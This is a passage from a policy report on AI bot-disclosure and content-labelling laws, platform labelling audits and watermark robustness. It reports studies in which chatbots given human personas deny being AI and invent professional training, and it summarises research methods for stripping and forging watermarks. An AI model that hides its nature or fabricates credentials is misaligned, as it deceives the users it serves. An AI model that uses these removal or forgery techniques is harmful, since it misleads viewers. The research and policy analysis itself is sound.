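SB 1001 doesn't specify who can enforce it or what a court can order (Swartz, 2019). It gives private individuals no right to sue, according to *I Am Robot* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie. Public prosecutors can instead treat violations as unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 for each one. The Unfair Competition Law also lets people sue if they have lost money or property, so someone cheated by a bot may have an indirect way to bring a case.

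A web search and two news searches found no enforcement action under SB 1001 in more than seven years. The searches did not cover court dockets or the Attorney General's archive, so an obscure case may exist. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to strengthen the law, does not mention any enforcement either.

The main problem is probably the low chance that an operator will have to pay the penalty, rather than the penalty's size. Suppose an account earns its operator $50 more by passing for a person, and a court would count the account as one violation. A $2,500 penalty would make hiding unprofitable if the operator had more than a 2% chance of paying it. But a prosecutor would have to find out who ran the account, prove the operator's intent, and collect the money. If the operator used a false name and lives abroad, the chance of doing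 all this is close to zero.

A prosecutor could easily find a bank that runs a customer service chatbot, but the bank has little reason to hide what the chatbot is. CapRadio's *Bot bill moves ahead in California Legislature but not without opposition* (2018) reports that Hertzberg set up a labelled Twitter bot, @Bot_Hertzberg, to show that bots could identify themselves and still be useful. His demonstration had the same weakness, since a senator promoting a disclosure bill had no reason to hide his bot.

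Some deceptive operators are easier to find. The Senate committee's 2018 analysis describes Devumi, which had about 3.5 million automated accounts and sold them as followers to more than 200,000 customers. But SB 1001 might not have covered its main business, because a bot that only follows someone communicates almost nothing that could deceive anyone.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) concedes that "bad actors likely would not disclose" their bots. The committee argued that labels on honest bots would still teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. But people who get used to seeing labels on bots may assume an unlabelled account is a person's. This is a real risk because, in Jin, Luca and Martin's disclosure experiment, many people were too trusting when information was not disclosed.

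AB 410 would have dropped the need to prove intent. It would have required any AI bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human to identify itself in its first message and answer truthfully when asked. Prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 and Microsoft supported it, but a Senate committee held it back on 29 August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025), so SB 1001 still has its original wording.

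### The free-speech objection

In its 2018 letter, EFF also objected to compulsory disclosure itself, arguing that a bot's posts are often a person's own speech, sent through a program. Its examples were a Twitter account that posted poetry without identifying itself as a bot, and bots that make fun of people who can't resist arguing, a joke that a label would spoil. EFF welcomed the final act because it covered only sales and elections, but raised the objection again over AB 410, a bill to cover bots used for any purpose.

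The Assembly committee replied that a disclosure rule leaves an operator free to publish anything else, and that courts usually review such rules less strictly than other restrictions on speech. It also argued that text from a language model is less clearly anyone's speech than a script that a programmer wrote line by line. That argument relied partly on a 2024 Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices. The committee accepted that the output of a bot built to express one person's views might still count as that person's speech.

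The reply is convincing for a company's sales chatbot but less so for an anonymous satirist. It also doesn't address EFF's practical concern that a rule covering all bots would lead to demands that people prove they are human. A state probably couldn't enforce such a rule against anonymous operators without some check of that kind. Limiting SB 1001 to sales and elections made it easier to defend in court, but also means it applies to few cases.

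Another California case may show how judges will treat AI disclosure rules. xAI challenged a law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, a federal district court refused to suspend the law, and California has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision.

### Later laws

Newer laws generally ask whether the user knew, or could have been misled, and do not require proof that the operator meant to deceive.

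| Law | In force since | When the duty applies | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI Policy Act | May 2024 | When a customer clearly asks; some licensed professionals must disclose unprompted in high-risk conversations | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | When a reasonable customer might take the chatbot for a person | Action under the state's unfair trade practices law |
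| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | At the start of a conversation and every three hours | Up to $15,000 per day |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | January 2026 | When a reasonable user might take the chatbot for a person; users known to be minors also get reminders every three hours | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act | August 2026 | When a person deals directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

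The New York and California companion laws are among 12 state laws on chatbots that hold ongoing, human-like conversations with users, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All 12 require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Washington's law goes furthest by also requiring providers to stop their chatbots from claiming to any user that they are human.

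Many disclosure duties apply to companion apps, which is odd because people who use these apps usually know they are talking to software. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute collected 356 reports from a British survey and from Reddit of people who had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Customer service accounted for 277 of the reports, and companions or AI therapists for only seven. Yet Tobey and colleagues note that every companion law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots used for business or other narrow purposes. The companion laws have other aims, such as protecting children and people at risk of suicide, and users who know at first that a companion is software may forget it over months of conversation. The laws in Utah and Maine come closer to covering the situations where most of the confusion occurs.

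Article 50(1) took effect on schedule. The EU postponed several AI Act deadlines when it amended the law in July 2026, but within Article 50 it delayed only the separate duty to mark AI-made content, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August. The table's figure for the maximum fine comes from FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg.

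The duty in Article 50(1) falls on the provider, the company that puts the AI system on the market under its own name. Regulators can find these companies more easily than they can find the person behind a fake account. However, a scammer who builds a chatbot on someone else's model may count as its provider, in which case regulators must again look for an anonymous operator.

Most of these laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. Nine of the 12 companion laws do not take effect until 2027. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general have so far relied on older consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws to police AI products. California may become more active. Its Attorney General plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues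 to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

### Whether chatbots admit to being AI

Utah's law relies on users to ask when they suspect that an account is a bot, and AB 410 would have required a truthful answer. Experiments show that language models often disclose that they are AI when they have no instructions to hide it, but rarely do when the operator has told them to hide it.

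*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested whether models would disclose that they were AI in romance scams, in which a scammer courts someone online to take their money. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona. They then asked each model five questions 20 times each, including "Are you a bot?" and an appeal that it is unethical to deceive people with AI. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 answers.

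*RealityTest* covers many more models and questions. The researchers asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI, then put the most direct of these questions to 17 text models and six speech models. Each model was playing a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instruction about disclosure. The text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of their answers, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, and Google's models were among the lowest. The rate was 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 86% for its later GPT-5.1, so training can probably make a large difference.

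These rates count evasive answers as failures, so a model with a 13% rate did not necessarily claim to be human the other 87% of the time. Among the text models, the wording of the question explained 26% of the variation in disclosure, while the choice of model explained 18%. Participants asked directly in only 31% of their responses. Disclosure was lower in scam scenarios than in customer service, although a scam victim has more to lose.

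The researchers then varied the instructions given to the three best text models and three best speech models. With no assigned role, these models disclosed that they were AI in 75–91% of conversations. Assigning a role reduced this to 52–78%, and adding "Never say you are AI" reduced it to 3–27%. Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from nearly 90% with no role to below 5% with that instruction.

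*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) found that giving a model a role can suppress disclosure even if nobody asks it to hide anything. Diep gave 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the persona of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, small business owner or classical musician, then asked questions about their expertise, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" Without a persona, the models acknowledged being AI in 99.8% of answers. This fell to an average of 36.2% with a persona, and some models described medical training they had never had.

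Diep never asked the models outright whether they were AIs, so his rates aren't comparable with those from the other two experiments. His most useful result came from a separate test of the neurosurgeon persona. Telling models to "always prioritize honesty" raised disclosure only from 22.7% to 26.2%, but telling them to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised it to 66.6%. An honest company could easily add the second instruction to its chatbot's prompt.

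A scammer would leave out the disclosure. AI companies could train their models to admit they are AI whatever the operator's instructions, and this would probably stop some careless scammers. But a determined scammer would still control the disclosure. They could switch to an open-weight model and retrain it, or run a simple filter that deletes any message containing "I'm an AI" before the victim sees it.

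### Labels that the platform attaches

A platform can put the label where the bot's operator cannot remove it. The Senate committee's analysis of AB 410 quotes *WIRED*'s tests of Meta's celebrity-style chatbots, which had the words "AI by Meta" beneath their pictures. When *WIRED* asked one of them, a chef called Max, whether it was an AI, it answered "I'm the real deal, baby!", but the label stayed on the screen throughout. Meta had made the chatbots itself, so it knew which accounts to label.

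Discord, a chat service, does something similar for bots that other people make. A developer registers the bot with Discord and receives a secret key, which lets the bot connect through an interface built for software. Discord then shows an "APP" tag, formerly "BOT", next to the bot's name. The developer can choose the name and picture but can't remove the tag. Most developers have little reason to avoid the tag, because the software interface offers features that ordinary accounts lack, such as custom commands.

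Discord's task is much easier than the one in early drafts of SB 1001, which would have required platforms to judge whether a suspicious account belonged to a person. EFF predicted that platforms would make mistakes. Discord only needs to know which interface an account uses, so it won't tag someone as a bot for typing strangely and doesn't need to ask anyone for identification.

The tag is good evidence that an account is software, but a developer can avoid it by having a program log in as an ordinary user, so its absence is only weak evidence that an account is human. Discord forbids this and can close such accounts, but it has to detect them first, which other platforms have found difficult. The Assembly committee cites a 2024 study in which Radivojevic and colleagues ran AI-controlled accounts on social media platforms, and the platforms neither detected nor removed them.

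## Labels on AI-made content: do they reach the viewer

Discord can tag bots because they connect through an interface that Discord runs. Labeling AI-made videos is harder for a social media platform, because another company's software usually made them. The platform has to rely on what that company put in the file, what the uploader says, or its own guess.

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, checked that the file contained a record identifying it as AI-made, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. All eight platforms removed OpenAI's record from the file, so nobody could use it to check where the clip came from.

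A label can appear without the uploader's help only if the AI company marks the file and the platform reads the mark and shows viewers the result. The uploader can also disclose the use of AI by ticking a box. Each of these steps is voluntary unless a law requires it.

### Metadata and watermarks

An image or video file contains the picture itself and metadata, which is information about the picture, such as the date and the camera model. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so in 2021 six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, joined together to develop a signed version called Content Credentials. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees it.

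When Sora makes a video, OpenAI's software creates a record that identifies Sora as the source. The software adds a hash, a short code calculated from the video that would change if anyone altered it, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature no longer matches if someone edits the record to name a Sony camera as the source, and the hash no longer matches if someone attaches the record to another video.

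This metadata, which the Post calls tamperproof, is protected against editing but not deletion. Deleting the whole record leaves a file that looks just like the billions that never had one.

A watermark is a pattern in the picture itself. In the simplest method, software stores a 0 by making a pixel's brightness an even number and a 1 by making it odd. Nobody can see the difference between a brightness of 200 and 201, but compressing the picture also changes brightness slightly and can scramble the stored 0s and 1s. More robust methods spread a faint pattern across the whole image so it can survive compression or a screenshot.

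Watermarks usually hold much less information than metadata, and only software built to detect their specific pattern can find them. In October 2025, OpenAI could detect the watermark in Sora's videos but kept the detector for internal use. Google has since made its own watermark, SynthID, easier to check. Tarre (2026) reports in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* that the company extended its verification tools to both products in May 2026.

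### What generators attach

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They had each make at least two images, including one of a PhD student and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata and watermarks and read the companies' documentation.

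Rijsbosch and colleagues found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. Five of those 19 marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata, which the researchers note is easy to remove, and only five of those twelve used Content Credentials.

Eight of the ten systems from companies that ran their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of those 40 used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which supply watermarking software with some of their models, but the watermark was often missing from the finished images.

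Visible labels were rarer. Four systems always put one on the image, and another five did so but let users avoid it. Three of those five removed the label for paying customers, which suggests that some customers prefer images without one.

The 38% is a share of systems, so ChatGPT and a little-known phone app count equally. The share of AI images with a mark was probably higher, because the largest companies mostly marked theirs. Rijsbosch and colleagues may also have missed some undocumented watermarks, because they could test only for watermarks that had a public detector.

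Large companies have expanded their marking since then. Tarre reports that Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names OpenAI, Apple and Nvidia among the companies working with Google on watermarking tools that use SynthID. Neither report shows how much AI content is still unmarked. In 2025, OpenAI's version of Sora for software developers attached neither Content Credentials nor the visible logo that the Sora app added.

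### What uploaders disclose

The uploader usually knows that AI made the video and could say so. According to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (Fortune, October 2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had by 11 October found 220 videos about the 2026 US midterm elections that were made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI.

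The true share may be higher, because the project could count only the videos it recognised as AI-made, and convincing fakes are easier to miss when they carry no disclosure. On the other hand, some of the videos it counted were only partly AI-made, and their makers may not have thought a label was necessary.

Advertisers also have a financial reason not to disclose AI use. Digiday's *The ad industry has an AI label problem* cites research from NYU Stern and Emory University suggesting that disclosure can make an advert up to 31.5% less effective. If that carried over fully to sales, labelling an advert that would otherwise bring in $1 million could cost $315,000. If the chance of getting caught were 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $31.5 million before disclosure became more profitable.

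### What platforms show

In October 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a much larger test than the Post's. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

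The Post and Indicator did not test whether someone could get a fake past the platforms by removing its marks, so the missing labels reflect neglect or incompatible software. Platforms would presumably label even less of the content posted by someone trying to deceive viewers.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. IPTC, the press industry body behind one of the metadata standards involved, compared which platforms recognised each company's files.

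| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Whose files it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of Google's and OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | None of Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

Most of these failures came from platforms and generators using different formats. LinkedIn didn't read the plain, unsigned tag that Meta put in its files. Instagram read that tag but not Content Credentials, although its owner Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Google and OpenAI used different versions of Content Credentials, and Pinterest's software could handle only OpenAI's simpler one. IPTC recommends that AI companies attach both the plain tag and Content Credentials, so that a platform that reads only one will still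 find a label.

Different formats can't explain all the missing labels. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the test files and missed those from one company, which implies that each of the three companies supplied about a third of the files. YouTube labelled 50% overall, including all of OpenAI's files and none of Meta's, so it must have labelled only about half of those from Google, its parent company. If Instagram's 105 images were split the same way, about 35 came from Meta, and Instagram labelled fewer than half of those.

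Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of the files in March than in October. Some of this improvement came from Google's generators, which had begun to attach Content Credentials more consistently. The rates also depend on the mix of files. Pinterest's rise from 55% to 67% isn't firm evidence that its software improved, because it would have scored lower in March if more of the files had come from Google.

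Labels seem to help when people see them. The Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, who found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake. But when labelling is patchy, the absence of a label is weak evidence that a video is real. Suppose that 20 of every 100 videos in a feed are AI-made and that the platform never labels a real one. If it labels half of the AI-made videos, 10 of the 90 unlabelled videos are still AI-made. At Instagram's labelling rate of 14%, about 17 of the 97 unlabelled videos are AI-made, so the absence of a label lowers the chance that a video is AI-made only from 20% to about 18%.

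### Platforms' explanations and false labels

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's findings in October 2025 and said that AI labelling was a work in progress. Google told the Post much the same about Content Credentials. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally and show nothing to users.

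Platforms also have reasonable motives for stripping metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that they do it to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A photo's metadata can reveal where someone lives, for example. But a platform could read the AI record first and keep that part. LinkedIn labelled every test file from Google and OpenAI, so a large company can clearly do this.

Platforms also sometimes label human work as AI, which is a more serious problem. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had put "Made with AI" on real photographs that they had only retouched. Adobe's editing tools had recorded the use of an AI feature in the metadata, and Meta's software took that to mean AI had made the picture. Meta changed the label to "AI info" that July. Signed metadata wouldn't have prevented this, because the record was accurate but Meta's label overstated what it showed.

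YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports similar complaints about TikTok, Instagram and YouTube in August 2026. It attributes them to the platforms' AI detection systems and says some creators regard the label as a "scarlet letter". Platforms need some way to catch unmarked files, but a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of real videos would mislabel 10,000 out of every million. Platforms may therefore have good reason to be cautious when their only evidence is a guess, but that is a poor reason to ignore a file that OpenAI or Google has marked as AI-made.

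Massin, speaking for Google, also objects that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. This could become a problem if every minor use of AI were labeled, but the platforms in Indicator's audits mostly showed no label at all.

### What the new laws require

The EU, California and China now have laws on marking or labelling AI content. They differ most in what they require of platforms.

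| Law | AI companies | People who publish the content | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Must mark output in machine-readable form from 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Organisations and professionals must label deepfakes and some public-interest text from 2 August 2026 | No labelling duty under this article |
| California's AI Transparency Act, as amended by AB 853 | Large providers must add hidden marks and offer visible ones from 2 August 2026 | No duty | Large platforms must look for standard marks and show users the results from 1 January 2027 |
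| China's labelling measures | Must add visible labels and metadata from 1 September 2025 | Must declare AI content when they post it | Must check metadata and label AI content from 1 September 2025 |

Article 50 mostly strengthens labelling at the start of the process, before platforms pass content on. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), platforms that only pass on other people's content are not responsible for labelling it and are merely "strongly encouraged" to preserve existing marks. The EU's separate Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society, for example by labelling deepfakes, but it does not generally require them to label AI content.

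This limits how much Article 50 can achieve. Suppose 40% of the AI videos on a platform are marked and the platform labels half of those. Viewers then see a label on 20% of AI videos. If the law got every AI company to mark everything, that figure would rise to 50% and stay there until the platform labeled a larger share of marked videos.

Article 50 also exempts private individuals. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media has no duty to label it, but an influencer who regularly earns money from such videos must label them. The maximum fine for breaking either the marking or the labelling duty is the same as for breaking the chatbot duty in Article 50(1).

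A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, signatories must generally mark images, audio and video in at least two ways, such as signed metadata plus a watermark, because no single method is good enough. They must also provide a detector, in most cases for free. By 2 February 2027, people should be able to check a file for watermarks without trying each company's detector in turn. Copied text loses its metadata, so the code accepts a single method for text, and it requires no watermark on passages under 200 tokens (about 150 words), which includes most social media posts.

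Two parts of the code could help viewers even if platforms do nothing. Professionals who publish deepfakes should put the label inside the picture where possible, so that it remains if a platform strips the metadata. The detectors let viewers check a suspicious video for themselves, although most people won't check a video that looks real. On 12 August 2026, around when the duties began, Indicator reported finding detectors for only six of 13 companies.

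The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google signed even though it had complained that many provisions in the second draft lacked a clear legal basis. Midjourney and Stability AI were not on the list, but both had marked their images in Rijsbosch and colleagues' tests. The legal duty applies to companies whether or not they sign.

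California's law does more to address the failures that the Post and Indicator found. AB 853, as signed in October 2025, requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect marks that follow a widely adopted standard, let users inspect the information in them, and, where technically feasible, avoid knowingly removing it. The original AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than one million monthly users and sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation per day. Enforcement should be easier than under California's bot law, because a prosecutor can upload a marked video and check how the platform handles it, without having to prove that anyone intended to deceive.

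AB 853 may not fix the mismatch between formats. A platform could argue that a particular tag or version isn't widely adopted, or that its software cannot feasibly preserve it. Even under the law, platforms have nothing to detect when a generator adds no mark.

China's rules handle that case with three levels of certainty. A platform labels content as AI-generated if it finds an AI record in the metadata, as possibly AI-generated if there is no record but the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform has only detected signs of AI itself. Similar wording might have spared Meta some of the photographers' complaints, since a suspicion is easier to defend than a flat statement that AI made the picture.

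The Chinese rules allow a company to provide AI-generated content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The company must keep a record of the request for at least six months, and the metadata should remain in the file. If the user posts the content without declaring that it is AI-made, the viewer will see a label only if the metadata survives and the platform reads it, or if the platform detects other signs of AI.

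## Watermarks when someone wants them gone

Indicator's audits of social media platforms used files whose marks nobody had tried to remove. Someone who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph can delete the metadata, leaving the watermark as the only mark. They can then try to remove the watermark too, or they can use a generator that never adds one. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can try to add a watermark to it.

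### How a statistical watermark works

A language model writes one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to hide a pattern in these draws. Before each draw, the software uses the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The result reads like ordinary prose, but anyone who knows the rule for splitting the vocabulary can repeat the split for each token and count the green ones.

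In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermarked texts averaged 159.5. They set the detection threshold four standard deviations above chance, at about 128 green tokens, which unmarked text reaches about three times in 100,000. The detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked texts. Most of the misses were predictable passages, where the watermark can add few green tokens. For example, a model that has just written "Barack" will almost always write "Obama", whether or not "Obama" is green.

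The choice of threshold matters more once someone has edited the text. Suppose 160 of a text's 200 tokens are green and someone rewrites a block of 120. The remaining 80 tokens contain about 64 green ones, and the 120 new tokens contain about 60 by chance, for a total of about 124.

| Green tokens needed | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | Rewritten texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 2% | 93% |
| 122 | 0.1% | 65% |
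| 129 | 0.003% | 25% |

A university that checked 100,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 2,000 at the lowest threshold and about three at the highest. But at the highest threshold it would miss three quarters of the rewritten AI essays.

Google's SynthID uses a more elaborate method for text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, a secret function gives every candidate a 0 or a 1, and the higher score wins. The detector checks whether the text's tokens score unusually high. Google tested this on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and users' feedback showed no loss of quality.

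When an image watermark stores a string of bits (0s and 1s) in the pixels, the detector counts how many it reads back correctly. An unmarked image matches about half of them by chance. For a 40-bit string, for example, *WMCopier* (Dong, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a threshold of 26 correct bits keeps false alarms below 5%.

### Removing the mark

Rewording is very effective at removing text watermarks. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports tests of three schemes, counting only rewordings that an automatic measure rated close to the original in meaning. Under two of the schemes, including Kirchenbauer and colleagues', rewording removed the mark from every text in which the detector had originally found it. Under an open-source version of SynthID, it removed the mark from 58 of 59 such texts. The SynthID result is weak evidence about Gemini, because the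 open-source detector had found the mark in only 20% of the texts before rewording.

In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine removal methods on 20 images that carried Google's SynthID watermark. Eight of the nine removed it from all 20. On the researchers' combined measure of image quality, the successful methods scored between 1.21 and 3.87, while the one that failed scored 4.07. A gentler setting of their own method also succeeded every time. Its reported error implies that a typical pixel changed by about 14 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Someone making a convincing fake can accept that difference because they don't need an exact copy.

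The test used only 20 pictures, so the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. Cao and colleagues also had to use Gemini to check each picture for the watermark, because Google had not published SynthID's detection code. Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on the watermark to stop a skilled forger.

California's AI Transparency Act requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) considers this beyond current technology. It says that novices can easily remove visible labels and that sophisticated attackers can remove even the most robust invisible ones. The law's exception for what isn't feasible may therefore matter more than the requirement.

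### The argument that no watermark can last

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without significantly reducing the output's quality. The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether one output answers the prompt as well as another. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, with enough repetition, can lead to almost any other good answer.

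The proof relies on the fact that a watermark with few false alarms can cover only a small share of all the good answers to a prompt. If an attacker keeps making small changes and rejects any that lower the quality, the text will eventually drift out of that share. The text doesn't have to keep its original meaning, since a student who wants a B, for example, can accept any essay that will get one.

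Zhang and colleagues used this approach to weaken three text watermarks to below the usual detection threshold. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the original texts slightly better, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1.

The main reply, *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025), disputes both assumptions. The researchers edited texts up to 1,000 times, then asked language models which of two starting texts each had come from. The models answered correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the texts had drifted far less than the proof requires. The best automatic judge of quality was only 77% accurate when checked against human ratings. On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% of the time after discounting texts that human reviewers thought had got worse.

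This is good evidence that the generic attack works poorly in practice, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which holds wherever its assumptions do, or show that other attacks fail. When Harel-Canada and colleagues reworded whole documents, they removed Kirchenbauer's watermark 44% of the time, or 18% after human review, whereas the 2026 tests removed it every time. Part of the gap probably comes from Harel-Canada and colleagues' stricter scoring. They counted a mark as gone only if the text scored within the normal range for unmarked writing, and they had people check the quality.

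Zhang and colleagues predicted that their assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved. The judges in the reply were models from early 2025 or earlier, so the attack would probably work better if the test were repeated with current models.

### Forged marks on real photographs

A forged watermark can make a real photograph look AI-made, which would help a politician dismiss an embarrassing picture. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend.

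Dong and colleagues copied watermarks onto unmarked images, most of them real photographs, without knowing how the watermarks worked. Across four schemes, detectors accepted 97% of the forgeries on average. The forgeries also fooled the system Amazon uses on its own generated images. The detectors allowed false alarms up to 5% of the time, but a stricter threshold would not have helped much because the forgeries matched almost 95% of the hidden bits on average, or about 38 out of 40. Requiring 35 matching bits out of 40 instead of 26 would cut false alarms to less than one in a million and still admit a typical forgery.

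Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) forged a watermark using only one watermarked image (*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*). *Reject and Report* (2026) argues that a watermark should let the model's owner reject forgeries and find out about them, and that no existing defence reliably does both.

Meta accidentally applied its "Made with AI" label to photographs that people had only retouched. Young and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause the same confusion deliberately, without forging a mark, by making a trivial edit to a real photograph with an AI tool that adds a genuine one. They recommend showing viewers which part changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original.

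They also recommend linking each watermark to a signed record held by the AI company. The record would contain a hash of the original file, so if someone copied the watermark onto another photograph, the hash wouldn't match. But the hash also stops matching if someone innocently crops or compresses a genuine AI image. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from signed records, watermarks and a third method based on matching similar images, and found that only 20 justified high confidence.

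### Generators that never add a mark

Anyone who has a good generator without a watermark doesn't need to remove the watermark from another generator's output. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that their question therefore matters only if the attacker's own model is much weaker than the watermarked one.

Companies can watermark everything their own servers produce, but they have much less control over open-weight models that people run on their own computers. If separate software adds the watermark, the user can leave that software out. Some developers build the watermark into the model instead, but *When There Is No Decoder* (2025) describes altering watermarked versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion so that they no longer added the mark, with no noticeable loss of quality. Rijsbosch and colleagues had already found that apps built on other companies' models often produced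 images without the watermark those companies supplied.

From January 2027, California will prohibit platforms that host AI models from knowingly offering any whose marks are easy to remove. This could make unmarked models harder for casual users to find, but it won't remove copies people have already downloaded.

Text is easier still, because some of the largest companies didn't mark it at all. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found no text watermark at Anthropic, while OpenAI had developed one but not released it. OpenAI was worried about tampering and about stigmatising people who use AI to write in a second language.

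### The detectors that California requires

For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS tested the detectors Indicator had found at six of 13 companies in August 2026. After 243 tests, Indicator reported that it had "fooled all but one", meaning that only one detector recognised every image from its own company's generator. A detector failed if it missed a single image, so this result doesn't show how often each one was wrong.

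These are largely the detectors that California's law requires. Since 2 August, large AI companies have had to offer a public tool that recognises images, video and audio made with their own systems. Indicator chose companies that appeared to pass the law's threshold of one million monthly users, so the seven without a detector seem to be breaking the law. However, Indicator relied on outside estimates of web traffic, which a company could dispute. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that only public authorities can enforce the law, so a user misled by a faulty detector cannot sue under it.

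"Detector" is a misleading name for most of these tools, because they look only for marks from one company's products. SB 1000, a bill to amend the law, would rename them "disclosure verification tools", according to the California State Assembly's analysis. EBU Spotlight (2026), a survey by Europe's public broadcasters, reports that OpenAI now uses Google's SynthID watermark, but OpenAI's detector still recognises only OpenAI's content and cannot check videos. Even if every company's tool found no mark, the content could still have come from an open-weight model.

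Public detectors also let attackers check whether a watermark is gone. Young and colleagues recommend additional safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or separate keys, before companies make their detectors public. California's deadline gave companies little time to add these safeguards.

### What a detected mark is worth

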